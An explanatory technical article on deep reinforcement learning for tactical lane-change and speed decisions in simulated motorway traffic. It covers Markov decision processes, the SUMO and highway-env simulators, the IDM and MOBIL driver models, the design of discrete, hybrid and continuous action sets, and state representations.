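# Reinforcement Learning for Lane-Change and Speed Decisions in Simulated Traffic: Discrete Actions, Collisions and Emergency Braking

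## Lane and speed decisions in simulated traffic: the basic concepts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers in automated driving use it to train agents that decide when a car or truck changes lane, speeds up or brakes. They train the agents in traffic simulators because learning takes a very large number of attempts, and many early ones end in a crash. The vehicle the agent controls is called the ego vehicle. At each decision, the agent usually picks one action from a short list, such as "change to the left lane" or "brake moderately", and a conventional controller turns that choice into steering and acceleration.

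### Levels of the driving task

Engineers commonly sort driving decisions into three levels. Strategic decisions set the route. Tactical decisions determine the manoeuvres over the next few seconds, such as whether to stay behind a slow lorry or overtake it. Operational control keeps the vehicle on the chosen path using the steering wheel, accelerator and brake. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Elements of Effective Deep Reinforcement Learning towards Tactical Driving Decision Making*, trace the scheme to a 1999 classification by Donges, who named the levels navigation, guidance and stabilization.

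A lane change is a tactical decision because it does not change the route or yet set a steering angle. It depends on the positions and speeds of a few nearby vehicles and is over within seconds. The choice of speed is tactical for the same reason, and the two decisions are hard to separate. A truck that comes up behind a slower car can brake or overtake, and the better choice depends on the gap in the next lane.

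In the system that Liu and colleagues built, a routing module suggests lanes, the trained agent chooses the manoeuvre, a planning module with its own collision checks computes a trajectory, and a control module follows it. The agent is the only part that learns. In other systems the boundary with the operational level is less clear, because some agents set the acceleration directly, which is close to operating the pedals. The terms also vary. Aradi (2020), in *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, places lane changes in a "behavioral" layer that he calls strategic, although most lane-change papers call the same decisions tactical.

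### A motorway scene as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has five parts. The simulation in *Automated Speed and Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2018) illustrates each part. A 16.5-metre truck with semitrailer drives in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway at its top speed of 25 m/s (90 km/h), surrounded by eight cars. The cars ahead drive at 60 to 85 km/h and those behind at 95 to 120 km/h, so the truck keeps catching up with slow cars while fast ones approach from behind. The agent makes a decision once a second.

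The state $s$ describes the scene at one moment: the truck's speed, the lanes available on either side, and the relative position, relative speed and lane of each car. The action $a$ is the agent's choice, for instance a change to the left. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each possible next state after that action. Nobody writes it down here; the simulator supplies it by moving all nine vehicles forward. The reward $r$ is a number that the agent receives after each step, higher for a longer distance covered and sharply negative for a collision. Last comes the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, which sets the weight of later rewards in the total, called the return:

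$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

A policy is a rule that maps states to actions, and learning is the search for the policy with the highest expected return. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, as in the truck scene, a reward ten seconds away keeps 90 per cent of its weight and one a hundred seconds away keeps 37 per cent. Liu and colleagues used 0.9, at which a reward ten steps ahead keeps 35 per cent. Zhu and Zhao (2021) note in *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* that lower values encourage more short-sighted behaviour. A lower value would give the truck less reason to change lane now to reach a free road half a minute later.

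The Markov assumption is that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action. Traffic violates this assumption if the state contains only positions and speeds, because two cars can match in both while only one driver is about to brake. In the truck scene, each car follows its own randomly generated speed profile, with abrupt changes more frequent than on a real motorway, and the agent cannot see the profile. The problem is therefore a *partially observable* Markov decision process, which adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each situation.

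Partially observable problems can't be solved exactly at this scale, so researchers approximate by treating the last $k$ observations as if they were the full state. Liu and colleagues stacked images from the latest three time steps. Hoel and colleagues found that the latest observation alone ($k = 1$) was enough for their truck, but a formula controlled all the other cars in their simulated traffic. Earlier observations could be more useful with human drivers, who may drift towards a lane marking for a while before they cross it.

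### Simulators, time steps and the end of an episode

SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), the most popular traffic simulator in Aradi's survey, is an open-source program that moves each vehicle individually. Time advances in fixed steps of one second by default, and SUMO's *Basic Definition* page gives a range from 0.001 to 1 second. All vehicles choose their speeds at once, based on the traffic one step earlier, so the step length is also the shortest possible reaction time, according to SUMO's *Safety* page. Erdmann (2015) explains in *SUMO's Lane-Changing Model* that lane changes are instant unless the user sets a duration, so a vehicle is wholly in the old lane at one step and wholly in the new one at the next.

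An episode is one simulated drive, and in SUMO the researcher has to define where it ends. After a collision, SUMO by default moves the following vehicle to the next stretch of its route and continues the simulation. In *Tactical Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2020) put a truck among 25 cars on a three-lane motorway, with one-second steps and four-second lane changes. They ended each episode after 100 steps, or earlier if the truck collided or left the road.

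By default, SUMO registers a collision as soon as the gap between two vehicles falls below the follower's minimum gap, which is 2.5 metres unless changed, even if the vehicles don't touch. Counting only physical contact requires changing a setting, so two studies that both report "collisions" in SUMO may have counted different events.

A second simulator, highway-env, is smaller and comes with a ready-made motorway task. Its default scene has four lanes and 50 vehicles and lasts 40 seconds. The program updates the vehicles' motion 15 times a second, but the agent makes a decision only once a second, so a full episode has 40 decisions. In the source code, a crash terminates the episode and the time limit truncates it. Leaving the road ends the episode only if the user turns that option on.

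The difference between termination and truncation matters for learning because no reward follows a crash, whereas the drive would have continued past a time limit. Hoel and colleagues therefore discarded the last experience of every successful episode, so that the agent learned as if the drive never ended.

SUMO gives an agent the exact position and speed of every vehicle and does not model cameras or radar. Aradi describes CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, as providing buildings, configurable sensors and variable environmental conditions, which SUMO lacks. An agent that chooses manoeuvres based on a list of positions and speeds has little use for these features.

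Most researchers also keep the physics simple, and Aradi gives computing time as the main reason. A vehicle model with three degrees of freedom can take 10 to 50 times as long to compute as a kinematic one, which ignores tyre slip. A model with nine degrees of freedom and realistic tyres can take 100 to 300 times as long. The kinematic model gives acceptable results only on dry roads and at sideways accelerations up to about 0.5 g, so it is unsuitable for simulating violent evasive manoeuvres.

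### The baseline driver: IDM and MOBIL

Two formulas recur throughout these experiments. The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, sets a vehicle's acceleration from its speed and from the vehicle ahead:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\,\Big[\,1 - (v/v_0)^{\delta} - (d^*/d)^{2}\,\Big], \qquad d^* = d_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed on an empty road, $a$ its maximum acceleration, $d$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. On an empty road the last term in the bracket vanishes, and the acceleration falls from $a$ at standstill to zero at $v_0$; a larger exponent $\delta$ delays the fall. In traffic the last term compares the desired gap $d^*$ with the real one. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $d_0$, the distance covered in a time headway $T$, and a part that grows with the closing speed and shrinks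 if the driver accepts a larger deceleration $b$.

Hoel and colleagues took their values from the original IDM paper: $d_0$ = 2 m, $T$ = 1.6 s, $a$ = 0.7 m/s², $b$ = 1.7 m/s² and $\delta$ = 4. Suppose a truck at its desired speed of 25 m/s approaches a car driving at 20 m/s. The desired gap is then 99 metres. If the real gap is 60 metres, the formula gives a deceleration of 1.9 m/s². At 30 metres it gives 7.7 m/s², which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. The model can therefore brake harder than the "desired" deceleration of 1.7 m/s².

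The second formula decides on lane changes. MOBIL, short for "minimize overall braking induced by lane changes", first applies a safety criterion. The new follower, meaning the vehicle that would end up behind the ego vehicle in the target lane, must not have to brake harder than a limit $b_{\text{safe}}$. If the change passes, MOBIL compares accelerations with and without it:

$$\tilde{a}_e - a_e + p\,\big[(\tilde{a}_n - a_n) + (\tilde{a}_o - a_o)\big] > a_{\text{th}}$$

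The subscripts $e$, $n$ and $o$ stand for the ego vehicle, the new follower and the old follower, and a tilde marks the acceleration after the lane change. IDM supplies all six accelerations. The first difference is the ego vehicle's gain. The politeness factor $p$ weights the two followers' gains and losses, and the threshold $a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes with negligible benefit.

With the settings of Hoel and colleagues ($b_{\text{safe}}$ = 4 m/s², $a_{\text{th}}$ = 0.1 m/s², $p$ = 0), the truck 60 metres behind the slow car gains 1.9 m/s² of acceleration by moving to an empty stretch of the next lane, far above the threshold. If a car in that lane is approaching from behind at 30 m/s, its desired speed, the change may force it to brake. The IDM formula gives a braking rate of 4 m/s² when the car is about 50 metres back, so MOBIL forbids the change at any shorter distance. At 55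 metres the car must still brake at 3.3 m/s², but MOBIL allows the change because a politeness of zero removes that loss from the sum. The researchers chose zero to make the comparison fair, since their agent's reward also ignored other drivers' lost speed.

The same study used IDM in three ways. Together with MOBIL, it was the baseline driver that the agents had to match. It also controlled the surrounding cars, which never changed lanes. Finally, it controlled the truck's speed for one of the two agents, which decided only on lane changes. In highway-env, the other cars use both IDM and MOBIL, so they also change lanes.

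A result such as "faster than IDM and MOBIL" always refers to one set of parameters. Hoel and colleagues' second agent could accelerate at 2 m/s², while the baseline could accelerate at no more than 0.7 m/s², which may explain part of any difference in speed.

### SUMO's default drivers: Krauss and LC2013

SUMO's *Specification* page lists the Krauss model as the default for car following and LC2013 for lane changing. The parameters of LC2013 control how readily a driver overtakes to gain speed, returns to the right-hand lane and makes room for others.

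The Krauss model starts from a safe speed, where IDM starts from a comfortable acceleration. Erdmann and Wagner (2025), in *SUMO's Interpretation of the Krauß Model*, state its core as an inequality:

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + v\tau \le \frac{V^2}{2B} + g$$

The left side is the distance the follower needs to stop, which is its braking distance from speed $v$ at deceleration $b$ plus the distance it covers during a headway $\tau$. The right side is the available distance, which is the leader's braking distance from speed $V$ at deceleration $B$ plus the present gap $g$. At each step the follower drives as fast as this condition, its acceleration limit and its top speed allow, minus a random amount that represents imperfect human driving. With SUMO's default values ($b$ = 4.5 m/s², $\tau$ = 1 s) and a leader with the same deceleration, a car 30 metres behind a leader travelling at 20 m/s may drive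 at up to 21.8 m/s.

Erdmann and Wagner list three conditions under which a follower using this rule never hits its leader: the time step must not exceed $\tau$, the follower must not brake harder than the leader can (SUMO's code has a workaround for this one), and the vehicles must start from a safe state. SUMO sets both the time step and $\tau$ to one second by default, which just meets the first condition. A lane change can break the last condition, since a vehicle that cuts in closely leaves its new follower going too fast for the gap. SUMO has safety checks against such moves, so a researcher whose program forces unsafe lane changes will see no collisions from them until the checks are turned off.

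Simulated cars that avoid crashes by design are convenient for studying traffic flow, but Erdmann and Wagner call this property "a show-stopper" for studying traffic safety, because dangerous situations then arise only if someone builds them in. In a lane-change experiment with default SUMO traffic, the ego vehicle is the most likely cause of any collisions, and the agent gets little practice responding to other vehicles' mistakes.

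### Origins

The first successful decision systems for automated cars followed hand-written rules. Several teams in the DARPA Urban Challenge, a 2007 competition for driverless vehicles, used state machines, which switch between fixed behaviours when set conditions hold. Liu and colleagues criticize such systems as tailored to particular environments. In the 2010s other groups, including Ulbrich and Maurer in 2013, treated the task as planning in a partially observable Markov decision process. This approach accounted for uncertainty about other drivers, but it required a simple, carefully hand-built model of how traffic evolves.

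Deep reinforcement learning removed the need for such a model, since the agent could learn from simulated experience. In 2017, Isele and colleagues applied a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return of each available action, to crossing intersections. Lane changing on motorways followed that year with *Tactical Decision Making for Lane Changing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Mukadam, Cosgun, Nakhaei and Fujimura, which is listed in *6 Spotlight Talks (3 min each)* (2017), from a workshop at the machine-learning conference NIPS. Their agent used "Q-masking". *Tactical Decision Making for Emergency Vehicles Based on A Combinational Learning Method* (2020) compares this technique to its own rule for rejecting impossible actions, such as a lane change to the right from the rightmost lane. In 2018, Hoel and colleagues presented their truck agents, and *High-level Decision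 Making for Safe and Reasonable Autonomous Lane Changing* by Mirchevska, Pek and colleagues presented a lane-change agent that addressed two weaknesses of the approach, unsafe actions and slow learning. Later systems kept much of this design. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews a series of driving agents that still choose from a short list of manoeuvres after a filter has removed the unsafe ones.

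## The list of actions the agent can choose from

The designer of a lane-change agent decides in advance what the agent can do, usually by writing a short list called the action set. Training can teach the agent when each action is useful, but it cannot add a manoeuvre that is not on the list.

### Five action sets

The simplest list has three actions: stay in lane, change left and change right. In 2018, Hoel and colleagues gave it to the first of their two truck agents and used the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to control the speed. Their second agent also controlled its speed and had six actions: four accelerations in the present lane (+2, 0, −2 and −9 m/s²) and two lane changes at constant speed. In 2020, Hoel and colleagues combined three accelerations (−1, 0 and +1 m/s²) with the three lane choices to make nine actions, and added hard braking at −4 m/s² as a tenth.

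Another list has five "meta-actions": faster, slower, idle, change left and change right. Each gives a controller a target speed or lane. *SARAD* (2026), a highway-env study that adds a small language model to predict collisions, trains a deep Q-network (DQN) to choose from this list. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the same list in CARLA. There, "faster" adds a fixed amount to the current speed, "slower" subtracts a fixed amount, and the simulator's own controller follows the target.

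Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2024), in *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave their truck agent eight actions, most of which resemble adaptive cruise control settings. Three set the time gap to the vehicle ahead at 1, 2 or 3 seconds, and two raise or lower the desired speed by 1 m/s. One leaves the time gap and desired speed unchanged, and the last two change lane. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) computes the truck's acceleration from the time gap and desired speed ten times a second.

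| Items | Contents | Used by | What the agent cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Stay, left, right | Hoel and colleagues, 2018, first agent | Choose any speed |
| 5 | Faster, slower, idle, left, right | *SARAD*; Yan and colleagues | Choose how hard to brake; change speed and lane in one decision |
| 6 | In lane: +2, 0, −2 or −9 m/s²; left or right at constant speed | Hoel and colleagues, 2018, second agent | Brake or accelerate while starting a lane change; brake at a rate between 2 and 9 m/s² |
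| 8 | Time gap of 1, 2 or 3 s; desired speed +1 or −1 m/s; keep settings; left; right | Pathare and colleagues | Order braking directly; change lane and settings in one decision |
| 10 | −1, 0 or +1 m/s² with stay, left or right; hard braking at −4 m/s² | Hoel and colleagues, 2020 | Brake harder than 4 m/s²; start a lane change while braking harder than 1 m/s² |

These omissions matter most when a lane change also calls for a change of speed. Suppose a truck at 25 m/s needs to move in behind a car doing 20 m/s in the next lane. The ten-item agent can slow down while changing lane, as a human driver would, by choosing "left" with −1 m/s². The six-item agent has to brake first and change lane later, or change lane without slowing and brake at the next decision, 25 metres further on. The three-item agent cannot drop back towards a gap behind it, because IDM adjusts the speed only to the vehicle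 ahead.

The spacing between the items also matters. If the six-item agent needs a steady deceleration of 4 m/s², it can only average that figure, with two seconds of full braking and five of medium braking in every seven. The deceleration changes by 7 m/s² at each switch. A passenger would notice, but the reward in that study did not include comfort.

With the eight-item list, the agent cannot control the brakes directly. It needs ten decisions, and therefore ten seconds, to lower the desired speed from 25 to 15 m/s. However, IDM brakes for a vehicle ahead whatever the agent last chose, and Pathare and colleagues report far fewer collisions with this design than with an agent that set the speed itself.

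All five lists also contain actions that make no sense in some positions, such as changing left from the leftmost lane. Hoel and colleagues let the truck leave the road and penalized the agent for it. In Yan and colleagues' two-lane setting, the same action leaves the target lane unchanged. Other designers remove such actions before the agent chooses.

### Why the list needs a hard brake

A vehicle that brakes from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $b$ stops after

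$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

The stopping distance from 25 m/s, the truck's top speed in all three truck studies, is about 313 metres at 1 m/s², 78 metres at 4 m/s² and 35 metres at 9 m/s². The ten-item agent observes vehicles up to 200 metres away. With only the nine combinations, its strongest braking would be 1 m/s², and a truck that began to brake the moment a stationary car came into range would hit it at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Stopping within 200 metres takes at least 1.6 m/s². The tenth item brakes at 4 m/s² and stops the truck with 122 metres to spare, so the agent can wait almost five seconds before using it.

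Gentle braking is enough for most of the traffic in that simulation. The slowest cars have a desired speed of 15 m/s. A truck that approaches one at 25 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs ten seconds to match its speed, and the gap shrinks by 50 metres in that time. Hard braking becomes necessary when a vehicle has stopped, brakes suddenly or cuts in close ahead. These situations are uncommon, so the agent gets few chances in training to learn when hard braking is useful. Hoel and colleagues also made hard braking the fallback action for when the agent's value estimates are too uncertain for every other choice.

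The stopping distances assume that braking starts at once. An agent that decides once a second may have to wait up to a second after a hazard appears before it can brake, which adds up to 25 metres to each figure. The 35-metre stop is also optimistic because the kinematic model in the 2018 study leaves out tyre limits, and a real truck would need more room.

### One-second decisions and four-second lane changes

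The truck agents choose an action every second, but a lane change takes longer. In Pathare and colleagues' simulation, the lanes are 3.2 metres wide and the truck moves sideways at 0.8 m/s, so a change takes four seconds, or 40 simulation steps. Hoel and colleagues also used four seconds in 2020. With the steering model in their 2018 study, a change took two to three seconds, depending on speed.

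At 25 m/s, the truck covers 100 metres in four seconds. If a car approaches from behind in the target lane at 35 m/s, the highest desired speed in the 2020 study, it gains 40 metres on the truck in that time unless the car brakes. A gap of 50 metres then shrinks to 10, so the agent has to learn to judge a gap by how large it will be four seconds later.

Designs differ on whether a lane change can be called off. In the 2020 study it could not, and once the truck had begun to move across, the agent could influence only the acceleration. Pathare and colleagues' agent makes no new choice until the four seconds are over, though IDM keeps adjusting the speed. In *PALCAS* (Ibork, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), roadside units direct automated cars on a motorway with many ramps, and the simulation cancels any lane change not completed within two seconds. *Safe Hybrid-Action Reinforcement Learning-Based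 Decision and Control for Discretionary Lane Change* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes lane changes instant, so there is no time to call one off.

A binding lane change is risky if the car ahead in the new lane brakes halfway through. A reversible one can leave the vehicle between lanes, as Hoel and colleagues found in 2018. In their simulation, a lane-change order only moved the target of the steering model, so the next order could move it back. When lane changes carried no penalty, the agent kept ordering changes in opposite directions and drove along between two lanes, although no single action on the list had that effect. The researchers fixed this with a penalty of 1 for each lane change, about equal to the truck's reward for one second at top speed. Making lane changes binding would also have prevented the problem.

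### Repeating an order across a lane marking

Binding lane changes also help the agent learn. At first an agent tries actions largely at random. If a lane change required six identical choices in a row from a list of three, random trials would produce a particular change only once in 729 attempts. Researchers therefore often make a single choice last for several steps. The usual technique is action repetition, in which the agent chooses once and the program repeats the choice for a fixed number of steps. It became common with agents that played video games.

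Liu and colleagues point out that repeating an action causes problems with lane changes, because the order "change right" is relative to the lane the car is in. Once a car moving from the first lane to the second has crossed the marking, the same order means a move to the third lane. If the program is still repeating the order, the car overshoots and has to correct.

Their remedy is to skip actions. The program issues the chosen action once, then several empty ones, while the planning and control modules continue the manoeuvre. The agent keeps collecting observations and rewards during this period, and the reward for the period is the average of those rewards.

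Liu and colleagues tested this in simulated town traffic with two-way roads and traffic lights. They trained each version of the agent ten times and tested every trained agent on 100 fixed episodes. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its destination, which required avoiding collisions and getting into the correct lane.

| Scheme | Success rate | Forward speed | Sideways speed |
|---|---|---|---|
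| A new choice at every step | 29.5% | 3.49 | 0.005 |
| Action repetition | 84.0% | 5.64 | 0.204 |
| Action skipping | 83.0% | 5.97 | 0.162 |
| Agent also chooses how long to skip | 27.5% | 4.96 | 0.182 |

Making each choice last longer, by either repetition or skipping, produced the large gain. When the agent made a new choice at every step, its sideways speed was close to zero, so it hardly ever changed lanes. Repetition and skipping were about equally successful, differing by one percentage point, or one episode in a hundred. Skipping reduced sideways movement by a fifth, as expected if it removes the overshoots.

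The last row shows that a longer list of actions does not always help. This agent could choose between a short and a long period for each action, and Liu and colleagues describe its action set as containing everything the repetition agent had. It did no better than the agent without any skipping. They suggest that having to plan over more decisions hurt the agent more than the extra choices helped it.

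Skipping also delays the response to sudden events. Liu and colleagues therefore shortened the period for lane keeping after training and left it long for lane changes. To prepare the agent for the new timing, they had randomly lengthened the first step of each training episode. They tested the change only together with two sets of rules that block some actions, and the results are weak evidence for it. Success rose from 84.5 to 86 per cent with one set and from 90 to 90.5 per cent with the other, while sideways movement increased in both cases.

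Extra inputs to the agent can also make the order unambiguous. Yan and colleagues add the target lane and a flag for being close to the boundary between lanes to their network's inputs, so that it can distinguish a car about to cross the boundary from one that has just crossed it.

The options framework is a more general way to handle actions that last for different times. De Cooman and Suykens (2025) apply it to motorway driving in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*. An option consists of the situations in which it may start, a rule that controls the vehicle while it runs, and a condition that ends it. For a lane change, the condition could be that the car has settled in the new lane. An ordinary one-step action is an option that can start anywhere and always ends after one step, so quick speed adjustments and slow lane changes can share one list. The agent chooses again only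 when the current option ends, but De Cooman and Suykens update the value estimates at every intermediate step, so the agent also learns from the middle of a manoeuvre.

### Continuous and hybrid actions

Acceleration and steering angle can be any number within a range, and an agent can output them directly instead of choosing from a list. A standard DQN cannot do this because it computes one value for each listed action and picks the action with the highest value.

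Shi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Driving Decision and Control for Automated Lane Change Behavior*, found a way round the problem for acceleration. They gave the Q-value, the expected return of an action, a fixed shape:

$$Q(s,a) = A(s)\,\big(B(s) - a\big)^2 + C(s)$$

Neural networks compute $A$, $B$ and $C$ from the state $s$, and the design of the network keeps $A$ negative. The Q-value is then a downward-opening parabola in the acceleration $a$, with its peak at $a = B(s)$, so the agent gets the best acceleration without searching for it. However, the formula allows only one peak, so it cannot represent a scene in which firm braking and firm acceleration are both good but anything in between is bad, as when a car must go either behind or ahead of another.

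In the same system, an ordinary DQN decides whether to change lane now or wait. This combination of a discrete choice for the lane and a continuous one for the acceleration is the core of what researchers now call a hybrid action space. *Hybrid Action Based Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Objective Compatible Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains the reason for this split. A neural network's output fluctuates from step to step. Fluctuations in the steering angle make the car's path unpredictable, which is a serious fault on a road with marked lanes. They are manageable in the acceleration, where the freedom to choose any value lets the car respond more flexibly.

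In a hybrid action space each discrete choice $k$ comes with a continuous parameter $x_k$ from its own permitted range $X_k$:

$$\mathcal{A} = \{(k, x_k) : k \in \{\text{left, stay, right}\},\ x_k \in X_k\}$$

The parametrized deep Q-network, a common algorithm for action spaces that combine discrete choices with continuous parameters, selects an action in two stages. One network outputs a parameter for each discrete choice, such as an acceleration of −0.6 m/s² for staying in lane, +0.3 m/s² for changing left and −1.2 m/s² for changing right. A second network estimates the Q-value of each pair of choice and parameter, and the agent carries out the pair with the highest value.

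Hybrid sets differ in whether the agent can order a lane change and an acceleration together. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses the discrete choice to limit sideways acceleration, so a change to the left permits only leftward values. The range for forward acceleration is the same for all three choices, so the car can brake at any available rate while changing lane. Xu and colleagues combine a yes-or-no lane decision on a two-lane road with any acceleration from −9.8 to 5 m/s². Ibork and colleagues use four items: left, right, a continuous acceleration, and keeping the present speed. Their agent can order either a lane change or an acceleration, but not both at once, which is also true of the six-item list of 2018.

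### Discrete, continuous and hybrid sets compared

Few studies change the action set and keep everything else the same. De Cooman and Suykens come closest. They compared agents that used discrete options, separate options for lane and speed, or a hybrid of options and continuous actions with a baseline agent that used continuous actions alone. The hybrid performed best under varying traffic conditions. Part of its lead over the baseline may come from the ready-made manoeuvres, which the continuous agent had to learn from scratch. The result is therefore clearer support for building known manoeuvres into the action set than for continuous acceleration.

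Jin and colleagues report that their hybrid method made driving more efficient, steadier and safer, both in a simulator and in scenarios based on HighD, a set of recorded motorway traffic. Their method also evaluates safety separately from overall performance and explores in a new way, so the action set can account for only part of the improvement.

Xu and colleagues compare two algorithms that use the same hybrid action set, and Ibork and colleagues compare three ways of training with a different hybrid set. Neither study includes an agent with only discrete actions. The second study shows that continuous acceleration does not guarantee smooth driving. The sampled cars' accelerations stayed between −1 and +1 m/s² with the full system, but swung across most of the range from −4.5 to 2.6 m/s² with the two baselines, which had the same action set.

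*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) compares action types in reinforcement learning generally. Of its three algorithms, DQN and proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, did best with discrete actions, while soft actor-critic did best with continuous ones. For DQN and PPO, but not for soft actor-critic, the type of action mattered less than factorization, which is how a designer splits an action with several parts into separate choices.

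The ten-item list treats each pair of acceleration and lane choice as a separate item, so it grows by multiplication. Ten accelerations and three lane choices would make 30 items, whereas factoring the action into two separate choices would need only 13 outputs. For DQN and soft actor-critic, the study found that choosing the parts one after another, with each choice depending on the earlier ones, was the most widely applicable method. PPO did better, and with much less computation, when the network that estimates values was split into parts. If this carries over to driving, a designer who uses DQN or PPO has more to gain from linking the lane and speed choices well than from making the acceleration continuous.

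The main argument for a short discrete list is that it is easier to learn. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* links large action spaces to slower convergence, more computation and inefficient exploration, and Liu and colleagues' failed experiment with variable skipping is consistent with this. A short list is also easier to supervise, because an engineer can read "change left" in a log and a safety rule can check ten items one by one before the agent chooses, which is impossible with infinitely many accelerations. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists interpretability as one of the qualities that designers using CARLA weigh against precise control.

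The argument against discrete actions is that they make control less precise. De Cooman and Suykens object that an agent with discrete actions can change speed only in fixed increments. Jin and colleagues add that an agent which sets long-term targets for a separate controller responds more slowly to changes in traffic.

These objections matter little for lane choice, because a motorway has a whole number of lanes and a car should spend little time between them. They matter more for speed, where coarse steps cause jerky driving and the lack of a hard-braking action can cause a crash. A continuous output is one remedy, but the eight-item list also produces smoothly varying acceleration, because the agent picks a time gap and IDM calculates the braking.

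## What the agent observes and how it learns to rank actions

To choose from its list of actions, an agent needs a numerical description of the traffic. A neural network uses this description to score each action, and training adjusts the network until the highest-scoring action is usually a good one.

### The state vector

In 2018, Hoel and colleagues described each traffic scene to their truck agents with a vector of 27 numbers. The first three describe the truck: its speed as a fraction of its top speed, a 1 or 0 for whether there is a lane to its left, and the same for its right. The vector for a truck at top speed in the middle of three lanes therefore starts with 1, 1, 1. Each of the eight surrounding cars adds three numbers, for its position, speed and lane relative to the truck. The lane number has five possible values, starting at −1 for a car two lanes to the right.

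The vector leaves out indicator lights, the other cars' accelerations and the distance driven so far. The researchers omitted the distance because they wanted behaviour suited to an endless motorway. Other designs include more. In *Automated Lane Change Strategy using Proximal Policy Optimization-based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Cheng and colleagues (2020) trained a car that had to change lane before a motorway exit. Their vector has 21 numbers, five for the ego vehicle and four for each of four neighbours. It includes accelerations, which make braking detectable before the speed has dropped much. Pathare and colleagues used seven numbers per vehicle, including both indicator lights and whether the vehicle is changing lane. With 15 cars in range and six numbers for the truck, their vector has 111 numbers.

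An extra input can help even if it contains no new information. Pathare and colleagues trained a truck agent that set its own speed, once with only the list of surrounding vehicles and once with the gap to the vehicle ahead added as a separate number. The list already included this gap, but to find it the network had to compare lanes and distances across all the vehicles. With proximal policy optimization (PPO), adding the separate number cut the share of episodes that ended in a collision or off the road from 39 to 29.4 per cent. The average speed rose from 18.2 to 19.4 m/s, so the improvement did not come from driving more slowly.

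Each figure is an average over five tests of 100 episodes, and random variation in the test traffic would not normally produce a difference of almost ten points. However, a deep Q-network (DQN) earned higher rewards without the extra number, though its rewards were very low either way.

Yildirim, Mozaffari and colleagues (2022), in *Prediction Based Decision Making for Autonomous Highway Driving*, gave the agent predictions of other cars' lane changes, which it could not read from positions and speeds. A separate network predicted whether and when each of six nearby cars would change lane within five seconds. The researchers tested five variants of DQN in recorded German motorway traffic. Across the five, the average number of collisions per test fell from 12.7 to 11.7 with the predictions, and to 11.1 when the agent received the true future lane changes instead. Even perfect knowledge of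 lane changes therefore removed only about an eighth of the collisions. Some of the remaining collisions were unavoidable because recorded cars cannot react to the ego vehicle and may drive into it.

### Why the order of the cars should not matter

A standard network has a fixed number of inputs, but the number of nearby cars keeps changing. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) notes that an input vector with too few slots leaves out some cars, while one with too many holds redundant data. Designers usually include plenty of slots and fill the empty ones with zeros or with an imaginary car too far away to matter.

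The order of the cars causes a second problem. Eight cars can fill eight slots in 40,320 ways, and all of these vectors describe the same scene. In a fully connected network, every input has its own weights. If the network learns from car 3 that a slow vehicle close ahead is dangerous, it has to learn the same lesson again for car 4. Leurent and Mercat (2019), in *Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, state the desired property, permutation invariance, as an equation:

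$$\pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N) = \pi(\cdot \mid s_0, s_{\tau(1)}, \dots, s_{\tau(N)})$$

Here $s_0$ is the ego vehicle's state, $s_1$ to $s_N$ are the other vehicles' states and $\tau$ is any reordering of them. The policy $\pi$ must give every action the same probability before and after the reordering.

Hoel and colleagues used a convolution, which applies the same small set of weights at many places in the input. Each of the 32 filters in the first layer reads the three numbers describing one car, then moves to the next car, so all eight are treated alike. A second layer refines the 32 results for each car. Max pooling then keeps only the highest of the eight values for each filter. If a filter responds strongly to slow cars close ahead, a high pooled value shows that such a car is present, whichever slot it occupies. The network computes the action scores from the 32 pooled values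 and three numbers about the truck.

With a fully connected network, the agent that controlled both speed and lane crashed in 14 per cent of test episodes, against none with the convolutional network. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the networks also differed greatly in size. Judging by their layer sizes, the fully connected network had about 280,000 adjustable weights and the convolutional one about 3,900. Training the fully connected network for longer, to 20 million steps, did not change its results.

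Huegle, Kalweit and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Input for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, used a related design called Deep Sets, which accepts any number of cars:

$$\Psi(X) = g\Big(\sum_{x \in X} f(x)\Big)$$

One network, $f$, encodes each car $x$ in the set $X$. The program adds up the encodings, and a second network, $g$, processes the sum, which does not depend on the order of the cars. *Dynamic Interaction-Aware Scene Understanding for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2019) extends this method to several types of object by giving each type its own encoder.

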